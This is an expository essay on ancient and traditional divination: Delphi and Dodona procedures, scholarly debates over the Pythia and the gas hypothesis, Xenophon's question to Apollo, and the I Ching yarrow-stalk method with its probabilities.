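# Oracles and divination as deference to sources whose reasoning is hidden

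## What oracles and divination are, and what deferring to them involves

Divination is a recognised procedure for getting hidden information by reading signs or messages that its users attribute to a source beyond ordinary human knowledge. Historians and anthropologists have found it in a very wide range of societies, where people have used it to pick a house site, trace the cause of an illness, time an attack or decide whether to marry. Around 400 BCE, for example, a Greek mercenary army was stuck in hostile country and short of food. Before any move the army sacrificed sheep, and a seer examined the livers. For several days the signs were bad for both marching on and foraging. The delay caused enormous resentment, but most of the men stayed put. The historian Hugh Bowden retells the episode in *Classical Athens and the Delphic Oracle* from the account of Xenophon, who served with the army.

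When a sacrifice gave an unfavorable answer, Greek armies often killed one sheep after another, hoping that circumstances had changed, or put a different proposal each time until one was approved. They could not ask why the answer was no.

An oracle is a place, person, object or procedure that answers questions and whose answers people treat as authoritative. The word covers the sanctuary of Apollo at Delphi, the priestess who spoke for the god there (the Pythia), and even a dose of poison or a sheep's liver. The consultant is the person or state that asks the question, which in Xenophon's story is the army. The diviner is the specialist who carries out the procedure or interprets its result, in this case the seer. Deference means believing or doing something because a source said so, without weighing the reasons oneself. Opacity means that the consultant cannot inspect how the source reached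 its answer, as was the case when the hungry soldiers deferred.

### Where divination stops

The usual dictionary definition of divination, finding things out by "supernatural" means, doesn't suit many of the people who practise it. Hong (2025), in *Divination*, collects ethnographers' reports of societies with no division between natural and supernatural. The Azande of central Africa, for instance, regarded witchcraft as an ordinary event. There are contrary reports, such as Bronisław Malinowski's from the Trobriand Islands, but Hong thinks the evidence is clear enough on balance to define divination from an outsider's point of view rather than an insider's.

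Hong ends up with two definitions of divination. In the narrow sense, it is ritual communication with gods, spirits or dead ancestors, who supply signs for people to interpret. This leaves out palm reading, tarot and the I Ching (or Yijing), the Chinese book of 64 six-line figures that people consult by counting stalks or tossing coins. So Hong adds a broad sense, which covers any cultural practice that is used to get information and looks implausible by present-day scientific standards.

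Hong's test case is guessing the sex of an unborn child. Ultrasound is clearly not divination, but a Chinese method that calculates the sex from the mother's age and the month of conception is. Some people guess from the mother's food cravings or the shape of her belly. They do no better than chance, but Hong does not count them as diviners because a biological link between cravings and sex is at least conceivable. The broad definition depends on whether a believable mechanism connects the sign to the outcome, regardless of how often the guesses are right.

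This fits how scholars use the word, and Hong is open about its being an outsider's scheme. But a practice can move in or out of the category as science changes, even though nothing changes for the person asking. The classicist Sarah Johnston, whom Hong quotes, illustrates the difficulty with a Greek diviner who saw a night-owl by day and predicted political trouble, and a farmer who saw a dark cloud and predicted rain. Both had learned that one thing signifies another. If the subject is deference, what the person asking believes about where the answer came from seems the better guide. The definition at the head of this section therefore requires that the answer be credited to a source beyond ordinary knowledge, though not necessarily a god. This includes the I Ching, whose users credit the answer to an underlying order of the universe, but excludes reading the shape of a belly, since nobody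 who does so claims to draw on more than common experience.

### Inspired and technical divination

The standard division of these practices into two kinds is ancient. Modern writers call them technical divination, in which someone reads signs by rule, and inspired divination, in which a god speaks through a person. In Cicero's dialogue *On Divination* (44 BCE, translated by W. A. Falconer in 1923), his brother Quintus makes the case for divination and describes both kinds. He says some diviners work by art. They know from long observation which signs go with which events, and they infer the unknown from the known. This group includes readers of entrails, lightning and the stars. Others foresee things without any art, in dreams or in a frenzy. Hong traces the division back at least to Plato, who preferred inspiration because he thought human interpreters of signs make mistakes.

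Quintus has some trouble classifying lots, which are devices such as drawn tokens or tossed coins whose results nobody present should be able to control. Drawing a lot takes no frenzy, so he separates oracles that work by lots from those that a god inspires. But he does not despise lots with an ancient tradition, and suggests that a god may guide the draw. Other forms of divination are also hard to classify in practice. Espírito Santo (2019) remarks in the encyclopedia entry *Divination* that most forms arguably need both inspiration and skill.

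A newer distinction classifies divination by what is supposed to make the answer true. Zeitlyn (2021), in *Divination and Ontologies*, takes it from the anthropologist William Matthews. In "agentive" divination, the guarantee comes from an agent other than the diviner, often one that possesses the diviner. In "calculatory" divination, it comes from performing the procedure correctly. A consultant can therefore ask a second expert to check a calculation or examine the same liver, but not to check a trance.

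Eight practices from Asia, Europe and Africa together span nearly four thousand years. The dates are rounded, and nobody has established when Ifá began.

| Practice | Where and when | What gave the answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamian liver reading | Iraq, from the early second millennium BCE | Marks on a sheep's liver | Clay tablets, including omen lists and reports to kings |
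| Shang oracle bones | North China, about 1250–1050 BCE | Cracks in heated bone or turtle shell | Inscriptions on the bones |
| I Ching | China, core text from about the ninth century BCE; still in use | One of 64 figures (hexagrams) and its attached texts | The book and its commentaries; fieldwork |
| Delphi | Central Greece, about the eighth century BCE to the fourth century CE | Words of the Pythia | Historians and other authors; some inscriptions |
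| Dodona | North-western Greece, tablets from the late sixth century BCE onwards | Uncertain | Lead tablets; scattered remarks in literature |
| Roman augury | Rome, by tradition from its foundation | Flight and feeding of birds | Cicero and other Roman authors |
| Ifá | Yoruba-speaking West Africa, later also the Americas; still in use | Palm nuts or a chain, which select one of 256 figures with verses | Recited verses; fieldwork |
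| Zande poison oracle | Southern Sudan and neighbouring areas; classic study 1926–30 | Whether a dosed fowl lived or died | Fieldwork and photographs |

### Three things a consultant may be unable to see

A person who consults an oracle or diviner may have no access to the mind of the supposed source, the physical process that produces the sign, or the work of the staff who put the answer into words. These three kinds of opacity are easy to confuse at a place like Delphi, but other practices separate them.

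In Greek liver reading, the liver was in plain view and little was hidden except the gods' reasoning. Bowden explains that professional seers were valuable for their skill, but anyone could learn the principles, and two people looking at the same liver should have reached the same conclusion. The questions usually called for a yes or a no ("Should we attack now?"), so a specialist had little control over the wording. A soldier could follow every step from the marks on the liver to the answer without knowing why the gods opposed an attack.

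The hidden part of the Zande poison oracle was a physical process inside a fowl. A 1927 photograph in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* shows an operator on the ground, holding a fowl's beak and pouring in the liquid, while a second man addresses his questions to the poison. Sessions took place away from people's homes, for secrecy and to keep off pollution and witchcraft. Those present saw both men at work but could not observe what happened inside the bird. Its survival or death was the answer, so no one had to compose one. The poison, which the museum describes in its note to another print as a strychnine-type substance from the root of a creeper, killed some fowls at once, while others recovered or showed no effect.

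Rome's Sibylline verses were written prophecies that the Romans, according to Cicero's Quintus, attributed to divine frenzy. The state chose ten men to interpret the verses and kept the text from the public. These men worked from the text rather than by watching birds or examining livers. A citizen who heard their advice could not tell how they had got from an old verse to a recommendation.

A procedure can also remove one of these problems and leave the rest. Zeitlyn reports Aaron Denham's account of the Nankani of northern Ghana, where a client may send a relative to a distant diviner with two sticks, each standing for one course of action. Neither the relative nor the diviner knows which stick means what, so neither can bias the result. The Nankani say the point is to stop spirit children from interfering, not to catch dishonest diviners. A process that everyone can watch may still have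 a fixed outcome. Roman magistrates took omens from sacred chickens, and food falling from a bird's beak was a favourable sign. Quintus calls these "forced auspices", because a chicken eating dough pellets is bound to drop some.

Quintus is untroubled by not knowing why divination works. He says of the marks on entrails: "I accept their meaning; I do not know their cause." He compares them to medicinal roots, which physicians use without being able to explain their effects, and he wants divination judged by its results. The comparison is fair up to a point, since not knowing how a remedy works is no decisive objection to it if it does work. But the argument then depends entirely on the record of results, which Quintus supplies mostly in the form of famous stories.

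### How far the deference goes

Consulting an oracle does not commit anyone to doing what it indicates, but at one extreme people obey it. According to Herodotus, Spartan infantry at the Battle of Plataea in 479 BCE took heavy casualties from Persian archers while they waited for their sacrifices to give favourable omens. Among the Azande, Espírito Santo notes, the poison oracle had the force of law, and a man who wanted to avenge a homicide needed its authorisation. He could appeal, but *Spiders In and Out of Court*, a comparison of divination in two African societies, points out that the final appeal was to the king's oracle, which used the same technique.

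Other people treat a single consultation as one piece of evidence and keep looking for more. Zeitlyn cites work by Suzette Heald on the Gisu of Uganda, among whom three independent diviners must agree before people identify someone as a witch. He also quotes Walter van Beek on clients who withhold information from the diviner, partly as a test, and often seek a second opinion, sometimes straight after the first.

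A consultation can also serve mainly to make the client think. Zeitlyn, who has compiled more than 600 cases of spider divination among the Mambila of Cameroon, interprets it, from the clients' side, as a way of testing how they understand their situation. Much of the effort goes into choosing the question. Someone who wants a house asks whether to build this year or wait. Someone with a sick relative does not ask whether the patient will die, because a yes would leave no hope. Zeitlyn's interpretation is close to the view, which Hong disputes, that accurate information was never the main point of divination. It also makes "deference" a less fitting word, because clients who leave with reasons of their own have used the oracle without deferring to it much.

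These attitudes are hard to tell apart from the outside. The Nankani consult several diviners over one problem, but Zeitlyn warns that this may not be a sign of doubt. Kirstine Munk found every combination among users of astrology in northern Europe, including people who use it without believing in it.

The same uncertainty divides historians of Athens, whose citizens consulted Delphi on 28 known occasions before 300 BCE. On the prevailing account, a Greek city mostly consulted an oracle to sanction a policy its leaders had already worked out, or else its citizens continued their disagreement by debating what the response meant. Bowden argues for something much closer to obedience, in which the Athenians asked the god the questions that debate could not settle, expected a clear answer and followed it. The example of the hungry mercenaries supports him, at least as a sign of how far Greeks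 would go. But the argument depends largely on which ancient reports one trusts, and Bowden objects that the prevailing account relies too heavily on Herodotus.

### What survives, and why it conflicts

Most famous consultations are known from literature, often written long after the event. These stories of kings, wars and the founding of cities tend to follow familiar plots, such as a god punishing a treacherous consultant. The problem is worst for Delphi, so the classicist Joseph Fontenrose sorted its responses by how soon after the event they were recorded. Inscriptions help check the literary accounts, but they are incomplete. Herodotus and Plutarch both mention an official at Delphi called the prophet, but none of the site's many inscriptions mention him.

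Ancient literature and the surviving written questions give very different pictures of Dodona, the oracle of Zeus in north-western Greece. A chapter by Pierre Bonnechere in Bowden and Eidinow's *Consultation and Cognition* (2026) compares the literature with the thin lead tablets on which visitors wrote their questions. Ancient writers variously credit the answers to male interpreters, inspired prophetesses, doves, a speaking oak, bronze cauldrons, lots and dreams, but none mentions the tablets. An edition of 2013 added about 4,000 texts, some 1,500 of them informative, and roughly as many again await publication. Less than two per cent of the questions are political. About one in five concerns marriage, and travel is the largest category in another catalogue, *A Catalogue and Summary of Published Questions by Individuals*. Earlier scholars had assumed that great oracles existed for high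 politics because they relied on ancient writers who recorded only the consultations they thought worth a story.

The tablets deserve more trust than the stories because people wrote them for the consultation, but they have their own biases. Almost all of them record only questions. The god's reply may have been spoken, or written on something that rotted, and Bonnechere concludes that nobody now knows who delivered it or by what method, though at least some visitors presumably did. Some visitors may have had a companion write for them, which makes it harder to infer anything about them from spelling or dialect. Even the number of tablets is a doubtful measure of the oracle's popularity, because it rises steeply in the fifth century BCE, just when the Athenian silver mines were producing large amounts of cheap lead.

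Fieldwork fills these gaps. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande at intervals between 1926 and 1930, could observe a question, its answer and what people did next. But an anthropologist sees one community at one time, and Zeitlyn complains that most writing on divination describes an idealised system learned from diviners rather than what clients do. The observer can also alter the evidence. While waiting for the spiders to emerge, Zeitlyn once discussed with a senior Mambila diviner whether a verdict of death must come true. Under questioning, the diviner insisted that divination does not lie, so the person will die. Zeitlyn thinks the conversation pushed him into this position, since in his ordinary practice the diviner held that recovery stayed possible as long as nobody asked.

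## How a question was put to the oracles at Delphi and Dodona

No ancient writer left a complete account of a consultation at Delphi. Herodotus and other writers of the fifth and fourth centuries BCE took the procedure for granted because their readers knew it. Plutarch, who explains the most, was a priest of Apollo at Delphi some five hundred years after Herodotus, when fewer people were coming. Historians usually fill the gaps in the early evidence with his details. Ornaghi (2026), in *L'oracolo di Delfi*, thinks the procedure more likely varied over the centuries than stayed the same, so it matters which writer describes each step.

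### From the permitted day to the written answer

The Pythia answered questions on one day a month, probably the seventh, because Apollo's birthday fell on the seventh of a spring month. She gave no answers for three months in winter, when people believed the god was away in the far north. That left nine days a year, or eight by some historians' count. Most of this calendar comes from Plutarch, who also reports that the oracle had once opened on only one day a year.

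One of Herodotus's stories doesn't fit the consultation calendar well. In 480 BCE, with a Persian army approaching, Athenian envoys received a terrifying answer and then a more hopeful one. Ornaghi points out that the two sessions must have been close together, perhaps on the same day. Either Delphi made an exception in wartime, the rule was looser than Plutarch implies, or Herodotus's story is unreliable.

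Some scholars think that people could also get a plain yes or no on other days from lots, such as pebbles or beans in two colours. Ornaghi considers this possible but calls the evidence scarce, ambiguous and fairly late. Flower (2018), in *Understanding Delphi through Tibet*, accepts the classicist Lisa Maurizio's argument that the Pythia herself never used lots.

The fees are better attested, because two inscriptions from the classical period record them. The historian Michael Scott gives the figures in the Chalke Festival's *Delphi*, a chapter of his history of the site. Formally, the money bought a small cake to burn on the altar. In 402 BCE Delphi agreed with Phaselis, a Greek city in Asia Minor, to charge seven drachmas and two obols for a question from the city and four obols for one from a private citizen. There were six obols to the drachma, so the city paid eleven times as much as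 the citizen. Four obols was about two days' pay for an Athenian juror, and the consultant also had to cover the journey and his lost earnings. In 370 BCE the island of Sciathus got lower rates of two drachmas for a public question and two obols for a private one. Delphi may have charged richer places more, or it may have cut its prices.

Consultants then queued, with Delphians first, followed by Greeks whose communities belonged to the council that oversaw the sanctuary, then other Greeks, and then everyone else. Delphi could also grant a person or city *promanteia*, the right to go ahead of others in the same group. The island of Chios received it after paying for a new altar, and the Chians carved a record of the grant on the altar, where the queue very likely passed. Consultants of equal standing drew lots for their place. Early evidence for this comes from Aeschylus's tragedy *Eumenides*,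 in which the Pythia invites Greeks to come in in the order drawn by lot.

Before the Pythia took her seat at Delphi, the priests poured cold water over a goat to find out whether the god was willing to answer. The evidence for this test comes from Plutarch. At other Greek sacrifices the animal only had to move its head, but according to a speaker in Plutarch's *De Defectu Oraculorum* (a dialogue on why oracles had declined, translated by F. C. Babbitt in 1936), the goat at Delphi had to shake all over, from the hooves up, with a quavering sound. Otherwise the priests didn't bring in the Pythia. Another passage of the dialogue explains the test as a check that the victim was sound in mind as well as body. For the same reason, priests offered meal to bulls and peas to boars, and rejected an animal that would not eat.

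Plutarch also describes a occasion when the priests forced the omen. A delegation had come from abroad, and the goat did not react to the first libations. The priests, eager to please, kept pouring until they had nearly drowned the goat and it finally reacted. The Pythia went to her place unwillingly. Her voice was harsh from the first response, and in the end she shrieked, ran for the door and threw herself down, while the visitors and officials fled. She died within days. Plutarch takes this as proof that the omens should be respected. Because he knew the staff, his account is also good evidence that priests could feel pressure to hold a session for important visitors, and that they decided whether one took place.

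A consultant from outside Delphi needed a Delphian to accompany him into the temple, where he made another sacrifice at the hearth. The Pythia was the only woman allowed into the inner part. In Herodotus, consultants walk into a hall, sit down and put their question to the Pythia, who is already there. Plutarch mentions a room for consultants, which archaeologists have not identified. If consultants stayed there while the Pythia sat elsewhere, someone must have carried the question to her. An Athenian cup of about 440–430 BCE shows a consultant face to face with a seated prophetess, but the scene is from myth.

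The Pythia answered aloud. Herodotus describes envoys who wrote her words down to take home, and Scott thinks consultants could also receive the answer from the priests, spoken or in writing. At Sparta, each of the two kings appointed two officials to consult Delphi, and the kings kept the texts. The sixth-century poet Theognis warned that altering an oracle was an offence against the gods. Little besides such warnings protected the text. Ornaghi notes that the god did not sign his responses, so the people at home could not check the copy against what he had inspired and had to trust the Pythia, the priests and their own envoys.

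### Who produced the words

Historians have disagreed for more than a century about whether the consultant heard the Pythia's words or a priest's. In 1907 Lewis Farnell described her bursting into wild utterance, which male officials then interpreted by a code of their own. Herbert Parke and Donald Wormell, whose catalogue of Delphic responses (1956) is still a standard work, thought she was in a kind of hypnosis and that the priests needed a good deal of imagination to turn her disjointed remarks into a response. On this view the priests in effect composed the responses, and put them into verse as the last step.

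It would also explain how the answers could be any good. Priests who talked to visitors from all over the Greek world would have known which plans were sensible. Scott has some sympathy with this idea but argues that Delphi could become a centre of information only after people had started coming in large numbers, so the priests' knowledge can't explain the oracle's early success.

Joseph Fontenrose argued in 1978 that the Pythia spoke clearly and directly to the consultants, usually in prose and perhaps with some excitement. Maurizio also argued, in 1995, that the words were the Pythia's own, but based this on a comparison with spirit mediums in other societies. Fontenrose plays down possession and rejects the famous riddling oracles, while Maurizio takes possession seriously and accepts that the Pythia could speak in riddles.

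The evidence that the Pythia raved is weak. Scott traces the popular image to mostly Roman and Christian writers, some of them hostile to pagan religion. Plato had called the Pythia's state *mania*, a word the Greeks connected with divination, and Latin writers translated this as *insania*, which just means madness. The poet Lucan probably copied his violent scene from Virgil's Sibyl rather than from anything that happened at Delphi. Plutarch, who was there, says that the Pythia felt calm and peaceful after a session. The episode with the half-drowned goat was remembered because it was unusual.

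Herodotus is a much earlier witness and had almost certainly been to Delphi. Compton, in *The Herodotean Mantic Session at Delphi*, collected what Herodotus says about the procedure and found no raving or vapours. Consultants understand the Pythia's words at once, even when they misjudge the meaning, and no priest acts as an intermediary. Herodotus's stories of corruption also suggest that she composed her own replies, since there would have been little point in persuading her if somebody else did. For example, when the Spartan king Cleomenes wanted an answer that would discredit his fellow king, a Delphian named Cobon persuaded the Pythia, Perialla, to give it.

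But Herodotus only partly supports Fontenrose. In Herodotus, the Pythia speaks as the god, usually in hexameters, the metre of Homer. Fontenrose trusts him on how a session ran but treats most of the oracles he quotes as legend, so he can reject the verses and still accept that the Pythia herself spoke. This is a reasonable way to read Herodotus, but it requires deciding which details in a story belong to the setting and which to the legend. Compton thinks Fontenrose's sober Pythia is partly the product of too much scepticism.

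Scholars disagree about whether the Pythia, a woman without literary training, could have improvised hexameters. Flower cites the classicist Hugh Lloyd-Jones, who thought that improvising them is easier than people imagine and improves with practice. Nino Luraghi draws the opposite conclusion from Dodona, where no verse oracles have been found, and he attributes the verses in Herodotus to storytellers. His comparison is weaker because nobody knows how Dodona produced its answers, and if it used lots, it had no reason to answer in verse.

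In Plutarch's *Why the Pythian Priestess No Longer Gives Oracles In Verse*, one speaker claims that Apollo supplies only the vision, while the voice, wording and metre come from the priestess, the Pythia. The dialogue also includes a rumour that poets used to sit around the tripod, her three-legged seat, and put her words into verse as she spoke. The Pythia of Plutarch's day came from a poor household, had little education and mostly answered in prose. Plutarch says that some oracles still came in metre, including a famous one given to a young priest who had broken his vow of chastity.

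On balance, this evidence suggests that the Pythia spoke for herself, in Greek that her visitors could understand. Whether she spoke in verse is less certain, and a priest or an oracle collector may well have improved the text afterwards. Bowden takes roughly this view, arguing that the verses were meant to give the record grandeur, not to falsify it.

### The gas hypothesis

Another long-running idea is that the Pythia was intoxicated. Diodorus of Sicily, writing in the first century BCE, is the first author to mention a chasm at Delphi. In his story, goats that came near it began to leap and shriek. Their herdsmen did the same and started to prophesy, and people threw themselves in. The Delphians then appointed one woman to prophesy for everyone and built her a tripod to keep her from falling in. The archaeologists who excavated the temple in the 1890s expected to find the chasm and were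 disappointed when they didn't.

The geologist Jelle de Boer, the archaeologist John Hale and Jeffrey Chanton revived the idea in a 2001 article in the journal *Geology*, with an explanation that did not require a chasm. According to Scott's summary of the research, two major faults cross beneath the temple, one running east–west and the other north–south, and the rock between them is cracked. The limestone is rich in hydrocarbons, and movement along the faults could drive small amounts of gas up through the cracks. The team tested the local water and travertine, a stone that forms in such fault zones, and found methane, ethane and ethylene. Doctors used ethylene as an anaesthetic in the 1920s, and it can produce a pleasant, disembodied trance. The team argued that enough of it might have gathered in a small closed room to affect the Pythia. Plutarch's remark that a delightful smell sometimes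 filled the consultants' room seems to fit this explanation.

The press liked this theory more than specialists did. Flower considers the scientific case "convincingly refuted" by two articles of 2007, one by D. R. Lehoux alone and one by J. Foster and Lehoux in *Clinical Toxicology*. The case is weakest on dose, because finding a gas in stone and spring water today does not establish how much of it a woman breathed in a room that no longer exists. No source before the first century BCE mentions vapours, and Plutarch's word for what rose from the ground, *pneuma*, can mean wind, breath or inspiration.

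In Plutarch's *De Defectu Oraculorum*, a philosopher named Ammonius objects that a vapour would affect anyone who came into contact with it, whether or not the goat had trembled, so there would be no reason to guard one woman's purity all her life. This is evidence against vapour as the whole explanation, although a defender of the vapour theory could answer that the ritual had grown up around a natural effect.

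Even if the geologists were right, a gas might put someone in a trance, but it would not supply the answers that consultants found useful for a thousand years. The hypothesis appeals most to people who already picture the Pythia as drugged and raving, which is the least supported part of the tradition.

### What the usual question left to the god

A consultant usually asked whether it would be "better and more good" (some translators prefer "better and more profitable") to do a certain thing, sometimes naming an alternative, or which god to pray to before doing it. Many consultations probably included both questions, with the one about gods coming second. King Croesus of Lydia, Delphi's most famous consultant, asked whether he would win a war, but according to Scott, such direct questions about the future were very rare.

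Suppose a man asks Apollo whether it would be better for him to sell his farm. He has already reviewed his affairs, chosen to ask about the sale and set aside his other options, so the god can only approve or reject the plan. A yes means only that selling is better than keeping the farm; the sale may still go badly. The question also leaves open whether "better" means richer, safer or more pleasing to the gods, and by what date.

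The second form leaves the god much less to decide, because if the man asks which god to sacrifice to before he sells, he is not asking whether to sell.

Cities put questions in the same way, and could restrict the oracle's choice even more tightly. Around 350 BCE the Athenians asked Apollo to decide what to do with some sacred land by choosing between two sealed jars, each containing one course of action. Other people worded the question that a city's envoys put to the Pythia, so the envoys may have had little say in it.

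In stories, the Pythia does not always accept the question. Herodotus tells of Battus, who went to Delphi about a speech defect and was told to found a city in Libya. He protested, but she was still repeating the instruction when he left. Compton suggests that she had memorised only one response, or refused to change an oracle under pressure, or would not give two oracles for the price of one. If such things really happened, Delphi could set a consultant's agenda for him. But the story explains the origin of Cyrene, a rich Greek city whose people had reason to claim that Apollo ordered its founding. Fontenrose accepted only 75 of the responses he catalogued as historical, in the sense that they come from sources of the time. There is much better evidence for consultants setting the terms themselves.

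By Plutarch's day, people asked everyday questions, such as whether to marry, go to sea or lend money, and cities asked about the harvest, cattle and public health. Plutarch presents this as a change from a time when great cities and kings brought important matters to Delphi. He may be right about the decline in Greek politics, but the tablets from Dodona suggest that private people had always asked mostly about everyday matters.

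### Questions on lead at Dodona

Thousands of lead tablets survive from Dodona, many of them bearing a consultant's own question. People asked about marriage, children, health, travel, work, property and theft.

A man called Cleotas asked Zeus and Dione, the goddess who shared the sanctuary, whether it would be good and profitable for him to keep sheep. This is the standard form of question, which asks for a verdict on a plan. Hermon asked which god he should turn to to have useful children by Cretaea, besides those he already had. He assumed that Cretaea would be the mother and that he lacked some god's goodwill. Lysanias asked whether the child Annyla was carrying was his. He wanted a fact that he had no means of discovering, rather than advice, so "it would be better" would not answer his question.

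This mixture of questions matters for the unsolved problem of how Dodona replied. The classicist Sarah Johnston has suggested that priestesses who did not know the question drew a lot marked yes or no. Such a lot could have answered Cleotas and Lysanias, but it could have helped Hermon only if he came with a list of gods to try one by one. Flower objects to Johnston's theory on similar grounds, because a few tablets carry answers in words, which a yes-or-no lot could not have produced. Robert Parker thinks that some other kind of lot could account for nearly all of these worded answers. If lots did supply most of the oracle's answers, the consultants had to do even more of the work beforehand, since drawing lots can only select among possibilities that someone has already set out.

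### Xenophon's question

Xenophon recorded the clearest ancient criticism of a badly framed question, which was one he had asked himself. In the third book of his *Anabasis* he explains how he came to be with the hungry mercenary army whose seer kept finding bad signs in the livers. In 401 BCE his friend Proxenus wrote to invite him to Asia, promising to introduce him to Cyrus, a Persian prince who was raising troops. Xenophon showed the letter to Socrates, who worried that the Athenians might hold a friendship with Cyrus against him, because Cyrus was said to have helped Sparta in its war against Athens. Socrates advised him to consult the god at Delphi about the journey.

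Xenophon went to Delphi and asked Apollo which gods he should sacrifice and pray to so that he might make his intended journey with honour and success, and come home safely. Apollo named the gods. When Xenophon returned and told Socrates, Socrates reproached him for not first asking whether it was better to go or to stay. Xenophon had decided for himself that he was going, and had asked only how to do it best.

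Socrates accused Xenophon of skipping the first of the two usual questions. Nothing in the procedure had stopped him. He had gone to the right place, asked in a recognised form and received a clear reply, but it didn't address whether he should go, which was the point on which Socrates had wanted the god's opinion. Anyone who later heard only that Xenophon had consulted Delphi before joining Cyrus would naturally have supposed that Apollo had approved of the plan.

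Whoever words a question has already decided more than their outward submission suggests. Xenophon never questioned the god's authority and obeyed scrupulously, yet he did exactly what he had meant to do all along. It is hard to tell whether he worded his question that way on purpose. He was young and wanted to go, and perhaps it did not occur to him to ask whether he should. But when he wrote the story up many years later, he let Socrates have the better of the argument, which suggests that he had come to see Socrates' point.

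Socrates told Xenophon that, since he had put the question that way, he must now do everything the god had told him. He did not treat the god's silence about the journey as permission or send Xenophon back to ask again. A defender of the oracle might reply that Apollo was free to answer the question Xenophon should have asked, as he did with Battus, but Socrates does not seem to have relied on that.

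So Xenophon made the sacrifices and sailed. Cyrus turned out to be marching against his brother, the king of Persia, and died in the first great battle, which left the Greek mercenaries stranded deep in enemy territory. Xenophon eventually returned to Greece, but Athens exiled him, and historians still disagree about whether his friendship with Cyrus was the reason.

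## How the I Ching and other casting methods produce an answer

At Delphi and Dodona, how a question led to an answer is either disputed or no longer known. With the I Ching, anyone can follow every step from a bundle of plant stalks to a page of the book and work out how often each result should come up.

An I Ching casting builds a hexagram, a figure of six stacked lines, from the bottom up. Each line is either unbroken (yang, the light and active principle) or broken (yin, the dark and passive one), and either stable or "moving". Moving lines turn into their opposites to form a second hexagram. The caster therefore needs a device with four possible results and uses it six times. The person consulting the oracle keeps the question in mind during the casting, but its wording has no effect on the counting.

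### From 49 stalks to one line

The traditional device is a bundle of 50 stalks of yarrow, a common wild plant. The person casting puts one stalk aside for the whole session and works with the other 49. To get one line:

1. Divide the stalks into two heaps without counting them.
2. Take one stalk from the right-hand heap and set it apart.
3. Count off the left-hand heap in fours until one, two, three or four stalks remain, and set those apart too. If the heap divides exactly by four, treat the last four stalks as the remainder.
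4. Do the same with the right-hand heap.
5. Gather up the stalks that are not set apart and repeat steps 1 to 4 with them, then do so once more, which makes three divisions in all.
6. Count the stalks still in play and divide by four. The result is 6, 7, 8 or 9.

A 7 is a stable unbroken line and an 8 is a stable broken line. A 9 is an unbroken line that moves, and a 6 is a broken line that moves. Each line takes three divisions, so a hexagram of six lines takes eighteen.

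The procedure would fail without the rule about exact division. If an exact division left a remainder of zero, the second and third divisions would always remove four stalks each, and every line would come out as a 9 or a 10.

### The odds

To work out the chances, assume that the left-hand heap is equally likely to leave one, two, three or four stalks.

In the first division, the two heaps hold 48 stalks after the single stalk is set aside, so the left remainder determines the right one. Left remainders of 1, 2 and 3 go with right remainders of 3, 2 and 1, and adding the single stalk makes five. A left remainder of 4 goes with a right remainder of 4, which makes nine with the single stalk. The first division therefore removes five stalks three times in four and nine stalks one time in four.

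In the other two divisions, the two heaps together always hold three stalks more than a multiple of four. If the left remainder is 1 or 2, the right is now 2 or 1, which makes four stalks with the single one. If the left is 3 or 4, the right is 4 or 3, which makes eight. Each total comes up half the time. Multiplying the chances across the three divisions gives the chance of each line. For example, a 9 requires removals of five, four and four, so its chance is 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/16.

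Most people now use three coins instead, because six throws are much quicker than eighteen divisions. Heads counts as 3 and tails as 2, and the total of the three coins is the value of the line.

| Value | Line | Stalks removed in the three divisions | Stalks left | Chance with stalks | Chance with three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Broken, moving | 9, 8, 8 | 24 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 7 | Unbroken, stable | 5, 8, 8 or 9, 4, 8 or 9, 8, 4 | 28 | 5/16 | 3/8 |
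| 8 | Broken, stable | 5, 4, 8 or 5, 8, 4 or 9, 4, 4 | 32 | 7/16 | 3/8 |
| 9 | Unbroken, moving | 5, 4, 4 | 36 | 3/16 | 1/8 |

The odds assume that the four possible remainders are equally likely, and they should hold for an honest caster. Nobody splits a bundle perfectly at random, but a person who aims for the middle will miss by a few stalks, and a difference of one stalk changes the remainder. If the size of the left-hand heap followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of only two stalks, each remainder would still come up between 24.5 and 25.5 percent of the time. Someone who could judge a heap exactly by eye could change the odds, since leaving 24 stalks on the left in the first division guarantees that nine are removed.

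With either method, an unbroken line is as likely as a broken one, so all 64 hexagrams are equally likely to come up first. Each line has a 1/4 chance of moving with both methods (1/16 + 3/16 with stalks, 1/8 + 1/8 with coins), so a cast has 1.5 moving lines on average. About 18 per cent of casts have none ((3/4)⁶), about 36 per cent have exactly one, and nearly half have two or more.

The coin and stalk methods differ in which lines tend to change. With coins, broken and unbroken lines are equally likely to change. With stalks, an unbroken line changes three times in eight and a broken line only once in eight, so the second hexagram tends to have more broken lines than the first. If a cast with no changing lines counts as ending on the hexagram it began with, stalks end on six broken lines about once in 17 casts and on six unbroken lines about once in 360. With coins, each comes up once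 in 64. Some traditionalists object to coins for this reason, and they are right that the two methods give different answers in the long run, although no single consultant could notice the difference.

### A complete cast

Suppose a woman wants to know whether to leave her job. She divides her 49 stalks into 22 on the left and 27 on the right, then takes one from the right, which leaves 26. Both heaps leave a remainder of two when divided by four, so she sets aside 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 stalks and keeps 44.

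She divides these into 19 and 25 and again takes one from the right. The 19 leave three and the 24 leave four, so with the one she took, she removes eight more stalks and keeps 36. She divides these for the last time, into 16 and 20, and takes one from the right. The 16 leave four and the 19 leave three, so she removes another eight. She has 28 stalks left, or seven fours, so the bottom line of her hexagram is a 7, which is unbroken and stable.

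She repeats this for the other five lines. The table follows the layout of the figure, so her first line is in the bottom row.

| Line | Stalks removed | Stalks left | Value | First hexagram | Second hexagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5, 4, 8 | 32 | 8 | Broken | Broken |
| 5 | 9, 8, 8 | 24 | 6 | Broken, moving | Unbroken |
| 4 | 5, 4, 4 | 36 | 9 | Unbroken, moving | Broken |
| 3 | 9, 8, 4 | 28 | 7 | Unbroken | Unbroken |
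| 2 | 9, 4, 8 | 28 | 7 | Unbroken | Unbroken |
| 1 | 5, 8, 8 | 28 | 7 | Unbroken | Unbroken |

To find the text, she splits the figure into two trigrams, of three lines each. Each of the eight trigrams has a name. Hers are Heaven below (three unbroken lines) and Thunder above (an unbroken line with two broken lines over it). Many editions print a grid with the lower trigrams down one side and the upper trigrams along the top. Her row and column meet at number 34, *Dazhuang*, translated as "Great Power" or similar.

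Each hexagram has a short general text and a text for each of its six lines. The general text for number 34 is essentially a remark that it is favourable to persist. Because her fourth and fifth lines moved, she also reads their texts. The fourth is a promise of good fortune, with images of a hedge that breaks open and the axle of a big cart. In the fifth, someone loses a sheep and has no regrets.

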